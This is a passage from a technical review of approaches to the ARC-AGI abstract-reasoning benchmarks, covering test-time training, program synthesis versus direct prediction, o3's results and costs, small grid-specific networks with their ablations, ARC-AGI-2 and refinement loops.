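"Error" here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Z is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when all the views agree, so log Z is zero or negative. The pooled prediction's error is therefore no larger than the average error of the views, and for a given average it gets smaller the more the views disagree. A single view could still have a smaller error than the pool, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the top candidate for a given puzzle is correct.

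Adding the parts of the system one at a time gave these scores on the public evaluation set:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, two random samples | 18.3% |
| With test-time training | 44.5% |
| With one candidate from each of 16 transformed versions | 62.5% |
| With selection by the product | 67.6% |
| With the threshold search | 71.6% |

Test-time training made the biggest difference. The 18 points from the transformed versions are harder to interpret, because the system also went from two candidates to 16. The extra candidates probably don't explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison, replacing the single most likely answer from each version with four random samples raised the score only from 67.6% to 70.8%. The five points from selection by the product are easier to interpret, because that step changed neither the weights nor the candidates. They come from reading the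 same answers in other forms.

The final system cost about two cents per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, built on the ARChitects' entry.

### Writing a program or drawing the answer

Test-time training is usually used with models that predict the output grid directly, whereas Greenblatt's method was to write a program and run it. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training copies of the same language model on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles. Some copies learned to write a Python function for the rule, and the others learned to write the output grid.

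One kind of model failed to solve most of the puzzles that the other solved. To rule out luck, Li and colleagues retrained the models several times from different random starting points, and models of the same kind kept solving similar puzzles.

The programs were better at counting and at rules that combine several steps, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. This is roughly what one would expect of rules written in Python, where counting takes one line but "more or less horizontal" is awkward to define.

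Another advantage of programs is that the system can test them on the examples, although about 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong test output. Direct predictions cannot be checked this way, but the method always produces an answer. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used direct prediction only when no program fitted. With more training data, programs alone solved 38% of the public evaluation puzzles, direct prediction alone solved 43%, and the combination solved 56.75%.

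Akyürek and colleagues later applied their test-time training and voting to Li and colleagues' direct model. This raised the share of the program writer's solved puzzles that the direct model could also solve from 42.2% to 73.5%. So most of those puzzles were within reach of a model that never states a rule. With the improved training, the direct model and the program writer together scored about 62% on the public set, close to the 60.2% average for people with two attempts. Akyürek and colleagues' ensemble scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

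Li and colleagues' full system required too much computation for the contest. A smaller version, with a few hundred programs per puzzle and no test-time training, scored 36.5% on the public evaluation set and only 19% on the private one.

They also ask whether it is cheating to train on 400,000 artificial puzzles when ARC is supposed to test learning from a few examples. They answer that the real training data is 160 programs they wrote by hand to solve public training puzzles, and that the rest are "remixes" produced by language models.

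One of their results counts against this. When GPT-4, rather than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions of the new puzzles, the program writer's score rose from 11.1% to 18.8%. The handwritten programs were the same, so the new puzzles must also have contained something useful from GPT-4, which in Chollet's terms gives the solver more experience.

### Training or extra views?

Li and colleagues also tested their direct model with and without test-time training, and with and without ranking its answers by their probability under several views. This is the best separation of the two contributions among the 2024 methods:

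| | Fixed weights | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking across views | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| Ranking across views | 35.3% | 43.0% |

Training added about ten points without the ranking and eight with it. Ranking added about six points without the training and four with it. The gains partly overlap, perhaps because a model that has trained on rotated copies already gives more consistent answers across orientations.

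Training and ranking do not correspond neatly to adaptation and representation, because test-time training also relies heavily on transformed copies of the puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues solved 16 fewer puzzles without them. Choosing the transformations also takes prior knowledge that ARC rules survive rotation and recolouring. The table does show that changing the view helps even when the weights stay fixed, and that extra views don't replace training on the puzzle.

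The scores are consistent with Franzen and colleagues' view that the model already has the ability and only needs the right conditions. They are also consistent with *ARC Prize 2024*, which interprets test-time training as recombining what a model knows into a new model for the puzzle. A model that fails before training and succeeds afterwards may have learned the rule from the examples or may have needed them only to bring out an ability it already had.

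### o3 in December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for o3, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores at two levels of computation:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |
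| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

With direct prompting and a single attempt, GPT-4o had scored 5% on the semi-private set and o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, 18%.

The costs are estimates that have changed several times. Willison (2024), in a blog post on the day of the announcement, reported $6,677 for the lower-compute run on the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for that run, but this seems to be left over from an earlier revision. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize has since adopted, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle, compared with about $5 per puzzle for a person.

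Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both levels, so the extra computation produced more samples rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as many samples raised the semi-private score by 12 points.

Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough". He thinks of an ordinary language model as storing many small programs and applying one in response to a prompt. Such a model can be very skilled, but it can't combine what it has learned into a new program when a puzzle needs one. He thought o3 could, and suggested that it searches through possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that lead to an answer, with another model rating which are promising. Each chain would act as a program in plain language.

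He said clearly that this was speculation. He also noted that such programs have a disadvantage compared with Python programs, because a computer cannot run them on the examples to see whether they work. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

The o3 result is difficult to explain by input format. The tested version accepted only text, so it received the grids in serialised form, as earlier language models had, and its accuracy still fell on large grids. It may have redescribed the grids while reasoning, for example by listing the objects in them. In that case the model, not its developers, would have changed the representation.

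### What OpenAI had trained it on

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, and the contest teams did much the same. Franzen and colleagues, for example, trained on many variations of all 400 training puzzles. But GPT-4o and o1-preview may not have had such training, so some of o3's lead over them could come from practice with the format. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training, so it could not test this.

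The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of training on ARC. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained this model directly on ARC, and it scored 41% and 53% on the semi-private set at its low and medium reasoning settings. But it also used less computation per answer than the earlier o3, could read images, and had extra training for use in products, and any of these differences could have lowered its score. At the high setting it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so there was no usable score to compare with the earlier model's 87.5%.

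### Is heavy search intelligent?

In a paper responding to the o3 result, Pfister and Jud argue that o3 tried huge numbers of combinations of operations it already had, and that its score reflects computing power rather than efficient learning of new skills.

ARC-AGI-1 was susceptible to this kind of approach. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the 2020 entries, which all used some form of brute-force search, together solved 49% of the private puzzles, although the best entry solved only about 20%. By the time of the o3 announcement, a large ensemble of low-cost contest entries could reach 81%.

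But the objection fits the 87.5% score much better than the 75.7% score. The lower score used only six samples per puzzle, which is not massive trial and error unless most of the search took place inside each sample's 56,000 tokens. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, so o3's guesses must have been far better than GPT-4o's. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, so Pfister and Jud's account of it is no more certain than Chollet's.

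Chollet's formula doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out computation. Under it, o3 would lose points for its training data but not for its 1,024 samples. A measure would have to include cost to address the complaint about search, and ARC Prize now requires cost to be reported with every result. *ARC Prize 2024* had already argued that a score should be attributed to a method and its compute budget together, since any method that searches can score higher by searching longer.

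*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require thousands of dollars of search per puzzle. The lower cost could mean that newer models learn new rules more efficiently, but it could also come from much more practice on similar puzzles.

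## 2025 to 2026: Small networks built for grids

OpenAI's o3 received ARC puzzles as strings of text and had to infer which cells lay above one another. Other researchers built small networks for grids, with the two-dimensional layout in the architecture, and trained them from scratch without any language data. These networks take little enough compute to train that researchers could remove one assumption, train again on the same puzzles and compare the scores. These comparisons are the most direct evidence of how much built-in structure matters.

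### A million examples of one puzzle

A vision transformer is the kind of network used in language models, adapted to images. It cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds a position code to each token because the network would otherwise have no information about where the patch came from.

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* tests whether a vision transformer can learn even one ARC rule from plenty of examples. The four researchers, three of whom had earlier built ARGA, trained a separate network for each of the 400 public training puzzles. The examples came from RE-ARC, a collection of programs by Michael Hodel that generate new grid pairs for those puzzles. Each network trained on about a million pairs that all followed one rule, then had to produce the outputs for 1,000 new inputs.

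The standard vision transformer solved 18% of these test grids. For three quarters of the puzzles, it solved fewer than 23% of the puzzle's test grids. Its patches were already single cells, so the failures weren't caused by coarse patches.

The likely cause was the position code, which numbered the cells of the flattened grid in order. In the puzzle of the bar and the wall, the ninth cell is the top of the red bar, at row 2, column 2. In a grid ten cells wide, the ninth cell is in the top row, but it gets the same code.

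The redesigned network pads every grid to the same rectangle, marks the grid's edges, and gives each cell separate codes for its row and column. It solved 66% of the test grids. The edge marks contributed about five points in a test on 100 puzzles, so most of the gain came from the fixed layout and the new position codes, which the paper doesn't test separately.

Even with a million examples, the network did worse when it had to learn the geometry of a grid by itself. Replacing the fixed row and column codes with codes that the network had to learn lowered its average score on ten puzzles from 73% to 40%.

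### Positions relative to other cells and to objects

The redesigned network still failed almost completely on about a tenth of the puzzles, especially those with holes, smaller grids inside the main grid, or objects of several colours. The final version, ViTARC, has three additions:

- **A mixer** lets the network learn how much weight to give a cell's position compared with its colour.
- **Relative positions** change how strongly two cells affect each other according to the number of rows and columns between them.
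- **Object positions** add an object number to each cell's row and column. An ordinary image-processing program finds the objects and draws boxes around them.

ViTARC solved 75% of the test grids over all 400 puzzles. The researchers then removed each addition on a sample of 100:

| Version | Test grids solved |
|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 16.0% |
| Two-dimensional layout and edge marks | 67.3% |
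| Full ViTARC | 78.8% |
| Full ViTARC without the mixer | 73.0% |
| Full ViTARC without relative positions | 60.8% |
| Full ViTARC without object positions | 75.4% |

The 18-point drop from removing relative positions overstates their value. Without them, ViTARC scores below the simpler network in the second row, because the object number takes up space in the code that rows and columns previously used. Relative positions partly make up for that lost space.

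The small average effect of object positions is also misleading, because about three quarters of the gain came from three puzzles, where scores rose by between 78 and 98 percentage points. Scores fell slightly on another 38. In one of the three puzzles with large gains, red cells that touch only at their corners form a single object, which people assume without thinking. Objects therefore help a lot when the program happens to draw the right boxes, much as ARGA's objects helped GPT-4 on some puzzles and not others.

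ViTARC doesn't measure skill-acquisition efficiency, because a network trained on one puzzle can't attempt another, and it gets a million examples where a person gets about three. On ten puzzles, the average score was still below 1% with 500,000 examples but reached 73% with a million. The researchers attribute this to the network's small size. However, halving the examples probably also halved the number of training steps, so repeated passes over fewer examples might have worked. The experiment does show that a standard design can fail to learn a simple rule from almost unlimited data, while a similar network with better position codes succeeds.

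### Vision ARC

Hu, Cy and colleagues, in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, built a network that can attempt new puzzles. Vision ARC treats a puzzle as image-to-image translation, in which a network turns one picture into another:

1. **Place the grid on a canvas.** The program enlarges the grid by a whole number, so that each cell becomes a square block, and puts it at a random position on a blank canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. The grid of the bar puzzle fits at up to nine times its size.
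2. **Cut the canvas into patches.** Each patch is 2 by 2 pixels, which gives 1,024 tokens. With one cell per token there are only ten different tokens, one for each colour. A patch of four pixels can have 10,000 combinations of those colours, so the network has less chance of memorising them.
3. **Predict the output picture.** The network chooses a colour for every pixel, in the same way that other vision systems label each pixel of a photograph as road or sky.

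The network also receives a task token, a list of learned numbers that identifies the puzzle. It never receives the example pairs alongside the test input, so it can learn a new puzzle's rule only through training.

Hu and colleagues first trained one network on the 400 public training puzzles, with 1,000 extra RE-ARC pairs for each. For a new puzzle, the system starts with a random task token and undergoes about 70 seconds of test-time training on the puzzle's examples and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them. It then makes 510 predictions, with the puzzle placed at different positions and sizes on the canvas, and selects its answer by vote.

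Vision ARC, which has 18 million weights, solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles when allowed two guesses. Its first guess was right 49.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it used only one view. Hu and colleagues also combined it with a U-Net, an older image network that uses local filters, and repeated the test-time training four times for each network. This ensemble scored 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% average for people with two attempts.

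### What each visual assumption adds

Hu and colleagues started with a plain version of the network and added one assumption at a time:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional positions, one cell per patch | 26.8% | |
| Two-dimensional absolute positions | 32.8% | 6.0 |
| Two-dimensional relative positions | 43.0% | 10.2 |
| Patches of 2 by 2 pixels | 45.4% | 2.4 |
| Free shifting on the canvas | 48.3% | 2.9 |
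| Scaling | 54.5% | 6.2 |

Together, these assumptions double the score. Repeated runs of the finished model varied by about 0.7 points, so even the smaller gains are probably real. But Hu and colleagues compared the versions on the same public evaluation puzzles they used for the final result, which may make that result slightly too high.

When Hu and colleagues put one-dimensional relative positions into the finished model, its score fell by only 3.5 points, to 51.0%, a smaller drop than the table would make it seem. The canvas may explain this, because it is always 32 patches wide, so the patch directly below another is always 32 places later in the sequence. A network can learn that number, and constant shifting and scaling give it many examples to learn from.

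Bober-Irizar found that o1-mini had trouble with enlarged grids. Vision ARC addresses this by training on scaled-up grids from the start, so it has to learn rules that work at any size.

The choice of network mattered less. U-Nets alone scored between 42.8% and 48.3%, and a vision transformer with 66 million weights did slightly worse than the one with 18 million, despite fitting the training data better.

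The experiments support only the claim that a small network needs some spatial assumptions to learn ARC rules from little data, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Vision ARC was never trained on photographs, and its "vision" consists of a few assumptions about space: that neighbouring cells belong together, and that a pattern stays the same when it moves or grows. Commercial models trained on far more pictures tend to do worse on ARC when they are given images instead of text.

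### Networks that revise their answers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) came out in 2025, shortly before Vision ARC. Like Vision ARC, they were trained from scratch on ARC data, but their designs center on a loop that lets the network improve its answer.

HRM has 27 million weights, divided between a part that updates quickly and a part that updates slowly. Its designers modelled this split on the different timescales of processing in the brain. TRM, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaces the two parts with one network of about 7 million weights. Hu and colleagues list ARC-AGI-1 scores of 40.3% for HRM and 44.6% for TRM.

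TRM keeps a draft of the answer and a scratchpad of numbers. The network updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and then repeats the process. During training, the program compares the draft with the correct grid after each round, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer. In the bar puzzle, if a draft put the bar one cell short of the wall, a later round could still move it, whereas language models that write a grid cell by cell can't change the cells they have already written.

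ARC Prize tested what contributed to HRM's score. It trained an ordinary transformer of similar size with the same procedure, and the transformer did nearly as well, so HRM's brain-inspired design had contributed little. ARC Prize attributed more of the score to the loop of repeated revision and to training on the examples from the same puzzles used to test the model.

Later work has improved the recursive approach. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for a simplified TRM with the same training data and test puzzles. It notes that URM, a related model, scores 53.8% with a single guess but has twice as many layers of processing and trains for twice as long.

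A network with few weights can still take a lot of computation to train. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the original TRM needed far more computation than the 2025 contest allowed. The paper instead trains a TRM in advance on 1,280 public puzzles, which took 48 hours on four high-end graphics processors, and then adapts it to the contest puzzles within the limit.

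### A small transformer for 67 cents

Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, doubts that the loop matters much either. He trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, with no loop, for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics processor, and it reached about the same score as TRM. Training the model and answering all the puzzles cost 67 cents in total.

The model gives each token a three-dimensional position code. Two of the coordinates are the row and column, and the remaining one presumably separates the input grid from the output grid. Like Vision ARC, the model learns an identifying list of numbers for each puzzle and gets only the test input when it answers. Vakde tested what happened without each of these features:

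| Version | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| One-dimensional positions | 24% |
| No identifying numbers for each puzzle | 24% |
| Separate training on each puzzle | 20% |

One-dimensional positions lower this model's score by 20 points, but lower the finished Vision ARC's score by only 3.5. The results are compatible because the distance from a cell to the one below it varies in Vakde's program but is constant in Vision ARC. Vakde's program packs grids of different sizes into one stream without padding, so the distance depends on the grid's width, while Vision ARC places every grid on a fixed canvas. A small network seems to need a reliable way to find the cell below, which either a two-dimensional code or a fixed canvas can provide.

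Without the identifying numbers, the model still solved about a quarter of the puzzles. It had no direct information about which puzzle it was solving, so it must have inferred the rule from the appearance of the test grid. This suggests that many ARC puzzles are easy to recognise once a network has trained on their examples.

Vakde's model, HRM and TRM all train on the examples from every test puzzle together. Vakde accepts that this is unrealistic, since a solver would normally meet new puzzles one at a time. Training this way doesn't always help. When Hu and colleagues tried it with Vision ARC, the score fell from 54.5% to 44.8%. They suspect that the longer training made the model forget what it had learned from the public training puzzles.

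### Learning from one puzzle alone

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains a new network from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's grids. The network has 76,000 weights, and ARC Prize describes such systems as extremely small for their scores.

CompressARC relies on the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. It searches for a compact description from which its network can rebuild all the known grids, and that description also produces the missing output. In the bar puzzle, a description that includes "the bar stops at the wall" can be shorter than one that describes each output separately, because the rule covers every example.

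ARC Prize reports that CompressARC scores roughly 20% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and roughly 34% on the easier training puzzles. On the same public evaluation set, Vakde's model scored 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately, and Vision ARC scored 26.4% without its earlier training. Three quite different designs thus solve roughly 20% to 26% of the set from a puzzle's own examples.

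Training Vision ARC on the public training puzzles beforehand adds another 28 points. Chollet and colleagues intended those puzzles to teach core knowledge, so this improvement is legitimate under ARC's rules.

Hu and colleagues say their 26.4% score shows that some ARC puzzles can be solved "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. This is true only of the network's weights, because its designers gave it two-dimensional positions and chose which transformed copies of the puzzles to train it on.

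### The scores side by side

These are the scores on the public evaluation sets:

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Vakde's transformer | not given | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified TRM | not given | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Vision ARC | 18 million | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Vision ARC ensemble | 73 million | 60.4% | 11.1% |

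The networks' weight counts are less comparable than they look. Vakde complains that TRM's count of 7 million weights leaves out more than 100 million learned numbers that identify puzzles, and thinks these make the system more like a lookup table. The network uses only a small part of those numbers for any one puzzle, but it still had to learn them.

Vision ARC scored about ten points higher than TRM, but it also trained on hundreds of thousands of RE-ARC pairs, and the two systems handled test puzzles differently. The lead therefore doesn't show that visual assumptions are better than recursion. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares the systems more fairly by training Vision ARC without RE-ARC and having both systems adapt to one new puzzle at a time, resetting before the next.

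Hu and colleagues also compare Vision ARC with commercial language models, using scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The comparison is a poor guide to which system is better, because the language models were tested on hidden puzzles and Vision ARC on public ones that its designers could study.

In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. This is over three times the Vision ARC ensemble's score, but probably on different puzzles, since the contest's public standings use the semi-private set (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Faisal names neither the model's designer nor its training data, so the result is little evidence about the effect of built-in structure. If the score is right, though, small networks have improved a great deal on ARC-AGI-2 within a year.

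### Which priors did the designers supply?

By Chollet's measure, these systems are appealing because they use little experience. They learn no language and have never trained on internet data. CompressARC comes closest to his ideal because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving.

Vision ARC was trained on many more examples. ARC's 400 training puzzles contain about 1,300 example pairs, and RE-ARC adds some 400,000. The extra pairs follow the same 400 rules, so they add little new information for their number. But to generate them, a person first had to work out each rule and write a program for it.

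Most of the designers' assumptions fall within the core knowledge that ARC permits. Two-dimensional positions are basic geometry, and ViTARC's boxes are a rough version of the human ability to pick out objects. The identifying numbers and the recoloured copies instead reflect knowledge of how ARC works, namely that each puzzle has one rule and that the ten colours are usually interchangeable. People taking the test have to infer that the colours are interchangeable, although they probably do so quickly.

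Under Chollet's formula, all of this counts as prior knowledge, whether or not ARC permits it. It is still much weaker prior knowledge than icecuber's 142 operations, because a row and column code contains nothing about moving a bar to a wall. The network has to learn that rule from the examples. The position experiments are therefore better evidence about representation than the object lists ARGA gave GPT-4, which could reveal part of the answer.

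Vakde wants to remove these aids. He calls it "bad" to design such assumptions into a model, and considers data augmentation a form of cheating. But the 67-cent result depends on such aids, since Vakde attributes most of the model's performance to "good representations", meaning the position codes and the identifying numbers.

A large enough model can apparently learn to handle grids without built-in structure. Even at its lower compute setting, o3 solved 82.8% of the same public evaluation set from plain text, though it had vastly more training than any of these networks and spent far more computation on each answer. For a small network with little data, the right position code can double the score.

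## 2025 to 2026: ARC-AGI-2 and the causes of rising scores

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, and systems that did well on the original puzzles did very badly on the new ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, list these scores on the semi-private sets as of May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024 contest winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
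| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

They treat anything below 5% as noise. By December 2026, the best score on the private set was 91.25%.

The file format stayed the same, so writing grids as text cannot alone explain the fall or the recovery in scores. But the new grids are generally larger, and language models already made more mistakes on large grids, so representation may still explain part of the fall. Researchers have since compared nine text formats on ARC-AGI-2 to find out how much the format matters.

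### What the designers changed

Chollet and his collaborators began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. One of their aims was to make brute-force search useless. According to ARC Prize's launch announcement (2025), the new evaluation sets exclude every puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest solved.

They also worried about leaks, because four contests had used the same 100 private puzzles and disclosed roughly 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the puzzles. In the 2025 contest, the live ranking used the semi-private puzzles, and teams got their scores on the private puzzles only after the contest closed.

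ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more ideas than the original ones. Chollet and colleagues say that one transformation, such as "objects fall down", was enough to solve most of the original puzzles. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale some coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on where the previous one ended up. In a third, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

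Extra steps are especially bad for a solver like icecuber, whose operations give about 1.7 × 10^17 programs of eight steps.

### A puzzle with its own key

Some puzzles contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the grid. In a public puzzle with the identifier e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. Every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. Here is a small invented version, in which 1 is blue, 2 is red and 5 is grey:

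```
Input                  Output
2 2 2 0 1 1 1 1 1      2 2 2 0 1 1 1 1 1
2 0 2 0 1 0 1 0 1      2 0 2 0 1 0 1 0 1
2 2 2 0 1 1 1 1 1      2 2 2 0 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 5 5 5 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 5 0 5 5 5 0 0      0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0
0 0 5 5 5 0 5 0 0      0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 5 5 5 0 0      0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0
```

The grey shape has two holes, so it turns blue. In another example the two-hole rectangle might be green, and the same shape would turn green. The solver has to notice that the rectangles at the top are a key and that only the number of holes matters, not size or outline.

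ARC Prize found that the reasoning models of early 2025 tried symmetry, mirroring and other transformations on such puzzles and identified connected elements, but never assigned meaning to the symbols.

Holes are also awkward to find in text, because a zero inside a shape is the same token as a zero outside it. The model can only tell them apart by checking whether the shape encloses the zero. So a failure on this puzzle could come from misreading the grid or from not thinking of the key. An object list that included "holes: 2" would remove the first problem but give away much of the answer to the second. ARGA's filters select objects by colour and size, so its language would need another operation to express this rule.

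### How people did

The designers wanted better human data than they had for ARC-AGI-1, so between November 2024 and May 2025 they tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in person. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to a calculation in the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, each person tried 33 test grids on average. How well participants did was not clearly related to their occupation or their experience with programming or puzzles.

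The designers kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 each, so that average human accuracy on the three differed by no more than one percentage point. If a system does much better on the public set than on the hidden ones, it is therefore unlikely that the reason is that the hidden puzzles are harder for people.

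Because of this selection, the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means only that somebody solved each puzzle. The average person did much worse. At launch, ARC Prize gave an average score of 60%. Chollet and colleagues later reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle.

The 75% figure may be slightly too high because some puzzles had only two testers and could qualify only if both succeeded. If half of all people can solve such a puzzle, two random testers will both succeed a quarter of the time, and in those cases its recorded success rate will be 100%. A model that scores 70% is better than the average person by two of the three figures and worse by the other.

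### From 3% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2 scores come from testing contest systems and commercial models under different rules. Contest systems run offline on limited hardware. In 2025 they had 12 hours and about $50 of computing for 240 hidden puzzles, or roughly 21 cents per puzzle. Commercial models have no such limit, but ARC Prize reports what they cost.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
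|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | Semi-private | 3.0% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | not given | 84.6% | not given |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not given | about 85% | not given |
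| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | Private | 91.25% | not given |

The Deep Think figure comes from IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2*, which collects scores from companies, blogs and leaderboards. Testing conditions vary, so small differences between the 2026 scores mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to result from that variation.

NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. NVIDIA says they fine-tuned a model with four billion weights, which is small for a language model. They started from the ARChitects' 2024 system, which used test-time training, and added many artificial puzzles, as well as parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

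The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their 2024 language model, which wrote grids one token at a time, with one that takes account of the two-dimensional layout and fills in masked cells over several rounds. Chollet and colleagues credit these spatial changes with a substantial improvement over the 2024 system. But NVARC scored higher with the older design and more training data. The two entries differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but they suggest that a better representation of the grid was not the only way to make progress, or the most effective one that year.

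The 2026 results are harder to explain. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first. Faisal attributes the year's gains in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not describe how Chen's system works or what data went into it. The jump from 24% to 91% is therefore not yet evidence for any one explanation. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can remove parts one at a time and measure the effect, as they did with Vision ARC.

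### Refinement loops

Greenblatt's 2024 method included a step in which GPT-4o saw what its program had got wrong and corrected it. ARC Prize calls repeated correction of this kind a refinement loop, and considers it the main development of 2025. In the puzzle of the bar and the wall, a loop might go like this:

1. **Propose.** The model looks at the examples and writes a program that moves the red cells four places to the right.
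2. **Check.** The computer runs the program on every example input. The output is correct for the first example but wrong for the second, where the gap is only two cells.
3. **Revise.** The model sees its wrong grid beside the correct one and writes a program that moves the bar until it touches the wall.

The loop continues until a program reproduces every example or the budget runs out. ARC suits this method well because each puzzle's examples can be used to test a proposed rule, though imperfectly.

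The software company Poetiq built a loop of this type around commercial models. Its software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, fixes errors and combines the results of several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

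The loop raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. For 120 puzzles, that is about $97 for 37 solutions without the loop and $3,720 for 65 with it, so each extra solution cost about $130. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts rather than from the feedback. Testing this would require spending the same $31 per puzzle on independent attempts by Gemini 3 Pro without feedback, and ARC Prize doesn't report such a test.

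Commercial models also seem to run loops of their own while reasoning. ARC Prize quotes reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and starts to recheck it. The extra reasoning in longer modes isn't always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that both models solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

ARC Prize expected AI companies to build such loops into their products, and this may have happened quickly. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% in December 2025, the same month ARC Prize listed Poetiq at 54%.

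"Refinement" is a rather loose explanation for the rising scores, though. Chollet and colleagues use the term for programs that a model rewrites, chains of thought, test-time training and the Tiny Recursive Model's repeated drafts. It covers nearly every method that has done well on ARC since 2024, and some that scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

### English, Python and an interpreter

The rule proposed in a loop can take different forms, so loops make it possible to compare rule languages. In December 2024, Jeremy Berman had the top score on ARC-AGI-1, 53.6%, using a system that evolved Python programs. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes replacing Python with English instructions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that the new system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

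A rule can be much shorter in English than in Python. "Use the key at the top to colour each shape by its number of holes" is one sentence, while a Python version has to define a hole, find the key and separate it from the other shapes. But an English rule is harder to check. A computer can run a Python program exactly, but a model has to carry out English instructions and draw the resulting grid, so a wrong grid may be due to a mistake in the drawing rather than in the rule.

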